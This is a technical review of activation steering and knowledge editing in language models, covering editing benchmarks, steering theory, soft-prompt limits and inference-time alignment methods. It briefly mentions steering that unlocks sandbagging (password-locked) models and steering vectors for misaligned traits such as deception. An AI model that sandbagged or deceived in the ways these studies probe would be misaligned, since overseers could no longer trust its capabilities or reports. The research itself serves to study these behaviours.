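Someone who learns that a country has a new president can also work out who the president's son is. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) tested whether edited models can make this kind of inference. Their method, MEGA, fits maps much as SAKE does but applies them over a range of middle and late layers. They compared it with in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, and with two weight editors, ROME and MEMIT, which calculate a change to MLP weights that ties the new answer to the subject.

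The table gives their success rates for LLaMA2-7B on 120 edits from CounterFact and 120 from Popular, a set of facts about well-known people and things. A question that continues from the new fact might ask who the new president's son is, while one that leads to it might ask who is president of the country where Chicago is.

| Method | What it changes | CounterFact, new fact | CounterFact, paraphrases | Popular, new fact | Popular, continues from the fact | Popular, leads to the fact |
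|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA | Activations | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| SAKE | Activations | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| ROME | Weights | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | Weights | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| In-context editing | Prompt | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

MEGA is very good at making the model state the new fact, but the model could rarely reason from it. Its 25% on questions that lead to the fact may overstate how well the model reasons, because the right answer is the new name itself. An edit that just makes the model say that name whenever the topic comes up would also produce the right answer. To name the son, the model has to use the new fact as a premise, which it did only 7% of the time.

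The weight editors also did poorly on these questions, so the failure is not limited to activation edits. Even stating the fact in the prompt hardly helped, which suggests the questions are too hard for this 2023 model or the test is flawed. Scialanga and colleagues did find inconsistencies in the dataset.

They also reported much better results for SAKE on the same model, with 44.3% on questions that continue from the fact and 27.6% on those that lead to it. One likely reason is that they had a language model write about 50 consequences of each edit and used these to build the map, whereas Cao and colleagues describe generating only paraphrases. If that explains the difference, some of the apparent reasoning came from the prompts used to build the edit.

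In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tested newer models on facts they could only have learned from the user. Qwen3.5 models with two and nine billion parameters received a statement such as "My dog's name is Pepper", followed by an ordinary request. Jumle recorded how the statement changed the activations at three late layers, averaged the change, and added it back in a later conversation without the statement.

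The models used the fact properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96 to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. At twice the strength, most replies mentioned the fact, but usually in a loop, as in "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The stored vector never improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions such as whether the dog is called Pepper. The edit carried the name from one conversation to the other, so it supplied information that was not in the weights, but the models could rarely use the name as knowledge about the dog.

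Jumle attributes this to how attention works. When the statement is in the prompt, the model can attend to it and extract what each new question needs. The stored vector is a fixed average, so it keeps only what is the same for every question. For a name, that is little more than the word to output. SAKE's task is easier because it builds its map from many wordings of one question and applies it at the point where the answer belongs.

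A vector can also capture the topic of a statement but miss the user's attitude toward it. Jumle stored "I can't stand jazz music" by subtracting activations recorded without the statement from those recorded with it, and the models became more likely to recommend jazz. Subtracting activations from the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", steered the models away from jazz.

### Many facts and outside memories

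Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning*, tried to store many facts in one trained edit. They prove, under some assumptions about how activations encode facts, that LoReFT has difficulty doing this without disturbing unrelated facts. An edit has to be large enough to change the answer and smooth enough to cover paraphrases, so it also moves other activations nearby. Their method, BaFT, adds a weight to each direction:

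h ← h + Σ w_k(h) · r_k (a_k·h + b_k − r_k·h), summed over the directions k

Here r_k is a direction, a_k·h + b_k is the target position along it, and w_k(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation h. The edit can therefore act strongly on one subject and barely affect another.

They gave LLaMA2-7B 1,000 facts one after another and tested it at the end:

| Method | New facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers preserved |
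|---|---|---|---|
| BaFT | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GRACE | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The activation edits worked much better than ROME and MEMIT on a long series of facts. GRACE stores its edits in a separate codebook and looks them up by similarity, which works for the original questions but very rarely for paraphrases. WISE did best overall. It trains a copy of some of the model's weights and learns when to use the copy.

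A memory can also keep the facts themselves outside the model. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) attaches one to a frozen Qwen3-4B. Small trained networks extract facts from the user's text and store them in a table, for instance under "Mark" and "profession". When the user asks a question, these networks look up the answer and add it to what the model's attention can read at layer 35 of 36.

The difficulty was finding a vector that would make the frozen model say the right word. A network trained to produce such vectors got all 68 training facts right and all eight new ones wrong. Wind also tried using the answer's row from the model's own output matrix, which has one row for each token, scaled up to the size of an activation. This worked for seven of the eight new facts. The method takes the fact that Mark is a doctor from the table and the direction that means "doctor" from the model's weights.

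This system found the right answer in 94.4% of 54 easy cases but only 57.6% of all 132. Most errors occurred because it misidentified the relation a sentence described. It can also inject only one token at a time, so it can't yet handle an answer such as "New York". An early version that wrote directly into late activations got stuck repeating "Mark", much as Jumle's models repeated "Pepper". Injecting the answer only at the first word of the reply prevented this. But only two layers remain to act on the answer, so the model has little chance to reason from it.

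### How much could an edit hold?

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Their models stored that much only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and stored about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models that memorised random data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

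These figures come from training every weight, but an activation edit acts through frozen weights. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a closer case, in which LoRA adapters on a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B stored about 2 bits of random text per trained parameter. The paper treats this as a lower limit. Freezing the rest of the model therefore doesn't necessarily reduce how much each trained parameter can store.

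The table applies 2 bits per number to the edits above. It assumes that each pair or fact carries 15 bits, a figure that is only a guess for BaFT's facts.

| Edit | Trained numbers | Capacity at 2 bits each | Bits it actually stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steering vector for Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | about 7,000 | – |
| One-direction LoReFT, LLaMA-13B | 5,121 | about 10,000 | about 3,800 |
| BaFT, LLaMA2-7B | 606,256 | about 1.2 million | about 9,500 |

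BaFT lost over a third of its facts while using less than 1% of this capacity, so lack of room probably wasn't the cause. A more likely cause is that it learned the facts one at a time, and later ones disturbed earlier ones.

By the same estimate, a seven-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits. An edit would need about 70 million trained numbers to add 1% to that, about seven times as many as in the LoRA adapter that Tan and colleagues compared with a steering vector. An activation edit could add a few hundred or a few thousand facts, but it is unlikely to replace a large part of pretraining. Wind's table avoids this limit because its facts are not stored in the edit's trained numbers.

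### Where the answer comes from

The same formula for editing activations can elicit knowledge in one experiment and store it in another. To tell which happened, we have to trace the answer back to its source.

| Edit | Source of the answer | Does it only bring out what the weights hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth direction computed from questions on other subjects | The weights | Yes |
| Direction that unlocks a sandbagging model on new questions | The weights | Yes |
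| REMEDI, with the biography already in the prompt | The current input | No, but it adds no fact that the prompt lacked |
| REMEDI, with only a name in the prompt | The sentence used to build the edit | No |
| SAKE, MEGA and Jumle's stored vectors | The prompts used to build the edit | No |
| LoReFT on random pairs, and BaFT | Training labels, now stored in the edit's numbers | No |
| Prometheus Mind | The user's earlier messages, stored in a table | No |

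Some edits draw on several sources, as Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model did.

To check whether an edit supplied a fact, an experimenter can change the fact and rebuild the edit. If replacing "Pepper" with "Rocky" makes the model say "Rocky", the name came from the experimenter. CounterFact applies this check on a large scale, using edits that make models produce false statements. By the same check, a truth direction computed from other subjects would not supply the answer. Reversing the labels might push the model towards wrong answers about Australia's capital, but it couldn't make the model choose Hobart over Sydney.

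The claim therefore holds when the people making the edit use no information about the answer and the prompt contains none. With these conditions, it is close to a truism, because apart from a lucky guess, a correct answer can only come from information the model already had.

### Is a new link new knowledge?

Someone could defend the stronger claim by pointing out that these edits only connect things the model already represents. GPT-J represented both Megan Rapinoe and tennis before any edit. Wehner and colleagues argue that representation engineering can't control a concept the network never learned, and every result above is compatible with that.

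A new link between familiar things is new information. If you hear that two of your friends got married, you learn something, although you already knew them both. Specifying tennis among 32 equally likely sports takes 5 bits, and no study of the weights could have revealed which sport the experimenters would choose. Most facts people want to add to a model are also new links between familiar things, such as which of two well-known candidates won an election. If such links didn't count as new information, fine-tuning a model on them wouldn't count as teaching it anything.

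The defence still supports a narrower claim about concepts and skills. None of these edits gave a model a concept it lacked. Turner and colleagues' doubt was about teaching a model a new skill, and showing that an edit can store facts doesn't resolve it.

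## What do the unchanged weights do with an edited activation?

The layers after an edit apply the same weights to the edited activation as to any other, even if nothing like it occurred in training. How much an edit can do therefore depends on how those weights respond to unfamiliar inputs. This is also relevant to whether an edit could teach a skill, a question the experiments on storing facts left open.

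### A changed bias

Because adding a steering vector at every token amounts to changing a bias, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, can compare steering with changes to the weights. If a layer computes Wh + b, the two kinds of change alter its output by

weight change: ΔW·h + Δb

steering: αv

The effect of a weight change depends on h, so the same weight change can shift the activation in one direction on a question about Australia and in another on a question about Illinois. A steering vector adds the same shift on both questions, so any difference in its effect has to arise in later layers.

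Edits such as LoReFT also depend on h. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small edits of this kind can closely approximate small weight changes. The edits work best at the end of a block, where they act on the MLP's output and the rest of the residual stream together. On average, edits placed there came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters.

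Even so, the two methods can't always make the same changes. Suppose a block outputs x + max(0, x), where the second term is the MLP's contribution. It turns 2 into 4 and leaves −1 unchanged. Fine-tuning that rescales the MLP's contribution can change the first result but not the second, while an edit that rescales the block's output changes both in proportion. Leaving 2 unchanged while turning −1 into −2 takes both methods, because the block then has to compute 2x − max(0, x). Adila and colleagues found that training both together improved on the better method alone by up to 3.8%.

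### The first-order effect

Let F stand for all the layers after the edit, so that F(h) is the list of output scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. If α is small, the scores change almost in proportion to it:

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α·J(h)·v

J(h) is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each score changes as each number in h changes. The gap between the scores of tokens A and B changes by α(J_A − J_B)·v, where J_A and J_B are their rows in the table. If the gap grows by 2, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. When the edit acts at several tokens, these effects add up.

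For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and the later layers favour "Canberra" over "Sydney" by

s = 2·max(0, h₁) − h₂

On one prompt, the activation is (1, 3), so s is −1 and the model answers Sydney. Here J is (2, −1). Adding v = (1, 0) at strength 1 raises s by 2, as the formula predicts, so s becomes 1 and the model answers Canberra.

On a differently worded prompt, the activation is (−3, 3) and J is (0, −1), so the formula predicts that v has no effect. That is correct up to a strength of 3. Beyond that, h₁ is positive and s starts to rise, and at 4.5 the answer changes. The formula describes the slope at the starting point, so it can miss changes further away. The error normally grows with the square of α and with how sharply the later layers curve.

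A threshold like this may be why accuracy on Le and colleagues' locked models stayed low before rising steeply. Another possible reason is that an answer changes suddenly when one steadily rising score overtakes another.

The example also shows how one fixed vector can affect two prompts differently. A vector added at the end of the network is much less able to do this, because only a normalising step and the readout remain. J is the same for every prompt there, apart from the normalisation, so the vector always favours the same tokens. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector, which mainly made solutions begin with "To", seems to have worked this way.

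Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the same approximation to turn fine-tuning into steering vectors. They find how fast an activation starts to move as a weight change grows from zero, and average the result over many prompts:

v = mean over prompts of (dh/ds at s = 0), where s is the strength of the weight change

The vector is accurate if activations move in nearly straight lines and in much the same direction on every prompt. It could therefore carry over a tone of voice that a model learned in fine-tuning. But it would probably lose most of a thousand separate facts, because each fact changes the activations for its own question and the vector averages those changes together.

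Quite different vectors can also have the same effect. If J·u is zero, adding u to a steering vector changes nothing to first order. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits, such as formality. The trait scores moved by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. This is fairly weak evidence, because a random direction usually has little effect on any particular trait. Tan and colleagues' finding that two nearly perpendicular directions could unlock the same model is stronger evidence. So a vector's success doesn't show that the model uses that direction to represent the trait.

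### Very strong edits

Before the readout, a language model rescales its last activation to a standard size. Adding 1,000 times (1, 0) to an activation of (3, 4) gives (1003, 4), which rescales to almost the same vector as (1, 0) does. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the strength grows, the output scores approach those of the steering vector alone, whatever the prompt. In their experiments on eleven models, strong steering towards joy made words such as "happiness" and "laughter" highly probable. Jumle's models, which repeated "Pepper" when steered too hard, may have been close to this limit.

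The first-order formula can work well at ordinary steering strengths. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B preferred a target concept as they increased the strength. The log-odds rose almost linearly at first, then levelled off. Scaling up a LoRA adapter or a direct weight change produced similar curves, so the levelling off is not specific to steering.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that, in a simplified model that has learned its data perfectly, the harm to general prediction is proportional to α² when α is small. Halving a small edit therefore halves its effect on the log-odds but cuts the harm to a quarter.

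### Editing a stored state

If later layers already compute something from a stored value, changing that value can change the whole computation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a sequence of moves and write down the state after each move. They used two sets of rules, and the order of the moves matters in both. One set is mathematically the same as turning and flipping a square, where a quarter turn followed by a flip gives a different result from the same moves in reverse order.

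There are eight possible states. Each combines a part that doesn't depend on the order of the moves with one bit that does. The researchers edited the activation at the token where the model had just written this bit:

h ← h + P(mean activation in the new state − mean activation in the old state)

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along 16 directions associated with the bit. The text stayed the same, so the edited activation no longer matched the state written there.

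If the model computes from the edited activation, it should apply the next move to the new state. It did so 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under the other, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions or outside the 16 directions. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned the same way, did so 93% and 94% of the time.

The edit might instead have made a particular answer more likely. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move, and the model's answer usually changed to match. They also copied in an activation from another sequence with a different next move. Under the first set of rules, the model's answer matched the move in the current prompt 80% of the time and the other sequence's result 20%.

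The edit added one bit of information that contradicted the prompt, and the weights already contained the rule for using it. The dog's name that Jumle stored rarely worked like this, perhaps because his models had no computation that read a name from the place where he added it. The rule here came from fine-tuning, not pretraining, so an edit can use anything in the current weights, whichever stage of training put it there. The experiment doesn't show that an edit can add a new rule.

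### Steering that works differently

Shih and colleagues then studied function vectors, a common kind of steering vector. To make one for translation, they gave a model prompts with ten English words and their Spanish equivalents, averaged the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token, and converted the average into a single vector. They tested it on prompts where the Spanish words were shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task.

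If the vector works by recreating the activation that a correct prompt produces, copying in that activation should also work, and so should adding the vector scaled to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. The table shows each edit's effect on the model's preference for the right answer, where 100% is the effect of copying in the correct prompt's last-token activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

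| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as large as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Successful steering can therefore produce an activation very different from the one the model would normally have. The natural activation may have had so little effect partly because later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier tokens, while the much larger vector outweighed their influence.

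These results come from one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. In Llama, other vectors of the same size had little effect or made the preference worse. But in Qwen, three other structured vectors did slightly better than the function vector, and a random one had an effect of 17.5%.

An unnatural edit can still elicit knowledge. Each function vector was the same for all 64 test prompts, so it couldn't contain the particular Spanish word or past tense that each prompt required. Those answers must have come from the weights or the prompt.

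### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt could produce. A model's length limit allows only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points is very unlikely to give exactly another, just as adding a random decimal to a whole number is unlikely to give a whole number.

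Steering vectors are harder to cover in a proof than random ones because people compute them from the model's own activations. The proof covers vectors made by subtracting one average from another, provided each average includes at least two prompts. A vector chosen to produce a match can do so at one token, but the match almost surely fails at the next. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts. The proof also assumes smooth activation functions, a finite number of ordinary training steps and exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers.

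The theorem doesn't establish Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, because different activations can lead to the same words. It also doesn't give a minimum distance between a steered activation and the nearest natural one. The researchers searched for matching prompts in three models and found none, but no search could cover every prompt. They have better support for their warning that successful steering doesn't prove that some prompt would have the same effect.

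The theorem doesn't show whether an edit adds knowledge. A tiny random vector would almost surely move an activation off every natural point without adding any knowledge. A vector that encodes the winner of a recent election also moves the activation off every natural point, but it adds a new fact. A prompt that states the winner adds the same fact, and its activations are natural by definition.

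### What frozen weights can compute

Much of the theory about frozen weights concerns prompt tuning, which places trained vectors, called a soft prompt, before the user's input. These vectors need not correspond to real words, so they amount to an activation edit at extra positions.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove that a specially built transformer can approximate any reasonably smooth function of its input, given the right soft prompt. They make a long list of functions, build a transformer whose weights can already compute all of them, and use the prompt only to select one.

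They also find a task with two examples that no soft prompt can teach a given one-layer transformer, however long the prompt is. Both examples end in the same token. At that token, attention mixes what it gathers from the input with what it gathers from the prompt:

attention output = λ·(output from the input alone) + (1 − λ)·(output from the prompt alone)

The last term is the same vector in both examples because it depends only on the prompt and the shared token. The prompt can therefore only move both results towards the same point, and Wang and colleagues choose answers for which no such point works. The proof assumes full-rank attention matrices and an MLP that maps few inputs to the same output. In their experiments, training the MLP solved the task almost perfectly, while lengthening the prompt stopped helping beyond a certain length.

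The argument also applies to a fixed steering vector added between the attention and the MLP. The vector moves both activations by the same amount, so it can't change the difference between them, as most pairs of answers would require. The argument doesn't apply to LoReFT, which can move the two activations by different amounts. Editing along two directions is enough for LoReFT to move any two distinct activations to any two targets.

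The limits are less clear in real models, which have many layers. Wang and colleagues prove that if every attention and MLP block changes its input gently enough, the network can't give two different inputs exactly the same output, whatever the prompt. This matters little for ordinary questions, since a model can answer "Canberra" to two different inputs without producing identical scores.

Within a single attention layer, a trained prefix can't change how attention is divided among the input tokens, because it takes the same proportion of attention from each of them. It can only add a bias to the result, as Petrov and colleagues argue in an influential analysis. Their argument doesn't extend to later layers, because the prefix changes the input those layers receive. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which trained prefixes altered attention patterns considerably, with longer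 prefixes altering them more. A steering vector can also alter attention patterns, because it changes the input to every attention layer after it.

In principle, changing only the biases can greatly change what a network computes. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studies networks whose other weights are random, so they have no knowledge to bring out. A large negative bias can switch a unit off, so training the biases can select which units take part in the computation. Adding a steering vector v to the activation h before an MLP turns Wh into Wh + Wv, which has the same effect as adding Wv to the biases. But an MLP usually has several times as many units as v has numbers, so the vector can't set each unit's bias separately.

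### When a prompt is enough

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained model as an ideal predictor that has to work out which task it faces:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | task, text) · P(task | text), summed over the tasks in pretraining

A prompt changes the second factor. If the target is a single task that had some probability in pretraining, a long enough prompt can bring its probability close to 1. If the target is a mixture of tasks, or requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task, a prompt may not be enough and the weights may have to change.

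The researchers trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with every bias equally likely. With prompts, they could easily adapt the networks to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but not to a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. After ten heads in a row, the ideal prediction for the next flip is 80% heads, but a predictor that allows every bias gives 11/12, or about 92%. A long, balanced prompt would lower this figure, but only by making the predictor give more weight to biases near 50%. Soft prompts helped but didn't solve the problem, while changing the weights could.

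Soft prompts went beyond the theory in one way, by making even untrained networks predict well. Since these networks had no pretraining, the prompts can't have brought out anything learned from it. This contradicts the strongest version of the claim that edits only bring out existing knowledge, although the tasks were very simple. For a single coin, for example, the best predictor gives the same probability every time.

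*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to activation edits. If concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions, steering adds a term to the log-odds between two concepts:

log-odds after steering = evidence from the text + log of the prior odds + a·α

The number a measures how strongly the direction acts. Suppose the text favours concept A over B by 20 to 1, but the prior odds of A are 1 to 100, so the combined odds are 1 to 5. An edit that adds 3 to the natural log of the odds multiplies them by about 20, bringing them to 4 to 1. On this account, steering changes how readily the model adopts a concept it already has, but can't give it a new one. This assumes that the edit acts along an existing concept's direction, which a trained edit might not do.

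It's also hard to say which tasks are new to a large model. When a prompt states who won a recent election, the fact is new to the model, but answering from a statement in the prompt is a familiar task. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments by Petrov and colleagues in which trained prefixes elicited existing skills but couldn't teach new ones. These results support Turner and colleagues' doubt about skills but don't prove that every kind of activation edit has the same limit.

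### Limits on text prompts

Prompts made of ordinary tokens have further limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can reliably give every possible set of answers, even with a different prompt for each set of answers. The proof covers prompts whose length is at most a fixed power of the answers' length.

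Part of the reason is that there are fewer short prompts than long answers. A similar limit applies to activation edits. A steering vector for Qwen2.5-7B holds at most about 57,000 bits, so it can't pick out every possible sequence longer than about 3,300 tokens. Trained edits have stored far fewer random tokens than that.

If a prompt is much longer than the question, it takes up the model's attention, and the model gives nearly the same answer to any question with the same length and last token. A very strong steering vector also makes the output insensitive to the question, but it does so through normalisation. Neither result transfers directly to soft prompts, which can make suitable transformers memorise any finite dataset, as Yu and colleagues note.

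They also prove that deciding whether a suitable text prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. No known method can solve every such problem efficiently, so failing to find a prompt is weak evidence that none exists. The proof doesn't cover vectors. Gradient descent can adjust those in small steps, but it can also miss a good edit.

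## How far can alignment methods that act at inference time reach?

Aligning a model means getting it to behave as people want, such as being honest and helpful and refusing to assist with crimes. Developers mostly do this by fine-tuning. Inference-time methods change the prompt, the choice of tokens or the activations while the model generates text, without changing its weights. How far they can reach depends on how much of the wanted behaviour the model is already capable of.

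### RE-Control, step by step

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, criticise earlier inference-time methods on this ground. They argue that prompting and guided decoding, which uses a score to choose among possible next tokens, depend heavily on the original model because they don't modify it. Their alternative, RE-Control, edits activations to increase a predicted reward:

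1. Have the frozen model answer each training prompt once, and record its last-layer activation at every token.
2. Score each finished answer with a reward model, a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.
3. Train a small network, V, to predict the final reward from the activation at any point in an answer. At the last token the target is the reward itself. At earlier tokens it is V's own prediction one token later.
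4. While the model writes a new answer, find the direction in which V rises fastest from the current activation and take a small step that way. Repeat this several times, then let the model choose its next token.

The edit u starts at zero, and each step changes it by

u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

Here s is the activation, ∇V gives the direction in which V rises fastest and the rate of that rise, and α is the step size. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, the researchers took 30 steps at every token with α = 0.5. Small steps keep the activation close to those V was trained on. Moving the activation much further made the text incoherent and repetitive.

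If V were a weighted sum of the numbers in s, its gradient would be the same for every s and the edit would be an ordinary steering vector. Kong and colleagues also tested a fixed edit of this kind on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare Vicuna's answer with the one people had preferred. Vicuna's answer won 57.6% of the time without an edit, 64.3% with the fixed edit and 75.6% with RE-Control.

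### Does RE-Control escape the original model's limits?

Like prompting, RE-Control leaves the weights unchanged, so the same objection applies. Its value function, V, estimates how good an answer will be if the unedited model finishes it. Editing activations to increase V therefore favours words after which the original model tends to do well. If the model never writes a good answer to some kind of question, there are no successful examples to train V on.

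In these experiments RE-Control also edited only the last layer, just before the readout. The edit could change the probabilities of the next token, and it affected later text only through the token the model chose. Kong and colleagues suggest that RE-Control beats guided decoding because editing activations is more flexible than changing token probabilities, but here the edit only changes token probabilities. Guided decoding with the same V scored 74.6% on the test where RE-Control scored 75.6%, although it took 32 hours while RE-Control took 51 minutes. RE-Control led by 7 to 17 points in three other comparisons.

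The scores also depended on the original model. RE-Control raised Falcon-7B from 42.3% to 58.0%, about the same as unedited Vicuna. On SHP, a set of Reddit questions, it raised Vicuna from 40.3% to 58.0%, close to unedited Llama-3 8B's 56.3%, and it raised Llama to 71.0%. The edit therefore improved scores about as much as switching to a better model did, but the better model stayed 13 to 18 points ahead when both were edited.

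RE-Control brings in outside information about which answers people prefer. Its value function V has roughly 34 million weights for Vicuna, enough to hold a great deal of this information. But the information mostly helps to select among answers the model could already give. For example, when asked for the easiest way to lie your way to the top of an organisation, the unedited Vicuna listed tactics such as exaggerating qualifications. With the edit, it warned that lying damages trust, and neither answer needed unusual information from outside the model.

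Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, make a bolder claim, that their method is not constrained by the base model's capability. It adjusts the output scores for all the tokens of a response together, looking for a response y to prompt x with a high value of

log p0(y|x) + α · r(x, y)

where p0 is the model's own probability and r is the score from an outside reward model. This is the same compromise between probability and reward as in reinforcement learning with a penalty, so the original model still counts.

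The claim holds up fairly well on harmful requests, though refusing them takes little knowledge. The method cut the share of harmful responses from a one-billion-parameter model from 66.0% to 5.6%, well below the 14.4% of an unedited eight-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the method raised another one-billion-parameter model from 32% to 58%, using a reward model three times its size. Picking the best of 64 ordinary samples with a reward model reached 57%, so the small model could already solve at least that many problems. On harder competition problems, best-of-64 sampling lowered accuracy, while the new method raised it from 27.5% to 32.0%, a gain of nine problems out of 200 that could be chance.

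### Edits compared with fine-tuning on preferences

Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control with two ways of training a LoRA adapter on Vicuna: reinforcement learning against a reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The average reward was 5.89 for the unedited model, 6.05 with DPO, 6.09 with reinforcement learning and 6.21 with RE-Control. RE-Control has an advantage over DPO in this comparison because V learned to predict the same kind of reward that the test measures.

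Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, repeated the comparison with three language models as judges. Their own method trains V on pairs of answers as well as on single scores, by adding the loss

margin loss = −log σ( V(preferred answer) − V(rejected answer) )

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if V gives both answers the same score and 0.05 if it puts the preferred one 3 points ahead. A further term keeps V's score for the model's own answer close to its score for the preferred answer, which discourages the edit from chasing ever higher scores. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 rated a model's answer above the one people had preferred.

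| Dataset | Model | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Vicuna-7B | 53.5% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| SHP | Hermes3-8B | 60.9% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B | 73.3% | 74.6% | 81.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Hermes3-8B | 73.1% | 73.6% | 75.8% |

Across the three judges, DPO beat Pref-CTRL in 10 of 12 comparisons and RE-Control in 11. Ashrafi and colleagues write that Pref-CTRL matches DPO, which slightly overstates its performance. On Vicuna with HH-RLHF, RE-Control earned a higher average reward than DPO, yet all three judges preferred DPO, so the earlier reward result probably overstated how well the edit worked. Still, edits that leave the weights unchanged came within about 7 points of fine-tuning according to one judge.

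### Which behaviours can steering shape?

Simple steering vectors work much better for some behaviours than for others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with prompts such as "You are Marie Curie." GPT-4.1 scored how well each response showed the intended behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting Llama |
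|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but struggles to "inject" knowledge. However, imitating Marie Curie did not require adding knowledge. The prompt contains her name but not her biography, so if the same model imitated her well when prompted, the knowledge it needed was already in its weights, and steering failed to elicit it.

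The paper is inconsistent about which model was prompted. Its text gives Llama 3.1 8B, the model the researchers steered, but a figure caption mentions LLaMA-2-70b. Even if the caption is right, a recent eight-billion-parameter model was surely trained on text about Curie and Einstein. The vector may have failed for the same reason as Jumle's stored facts, which is that an average over many responses loses the details each question needs. The researchers also steered only one layer, so a different edit might do better.

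The small advantage on personality may also come with less coherent and less relevant responses. Averaged over all behaviours and trials, steered responses scored 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance. Prompted responses scored about 88 for coherence, and 79 and 82 for relevance from the two prompted models. The steered averages may include steering strengths well past the best setting.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, *AxBench*, that included fine-tuning. They tried to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answers of two Gemma 2 models. A judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for using the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA 0.62 and a difference-of-averages vector only 0.24.

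LoReFT, the trained edit that can also memorise random pairs, scored 0.74. Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning, but it edits activations, so not every activation edit performs poorly. The plain vector was among the best methods for detecting a concept in text, with an AUROC of 0.94, so a direction can detect a concept very well and still be a poor way to produce it.

Directions from sparse autoencoders scored even lower, at 0.17, though later work disputes this result. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the score by choosing directions based on their effect on the output, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoder directions can outperform simple baselines.

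### When steering fails and what it damages

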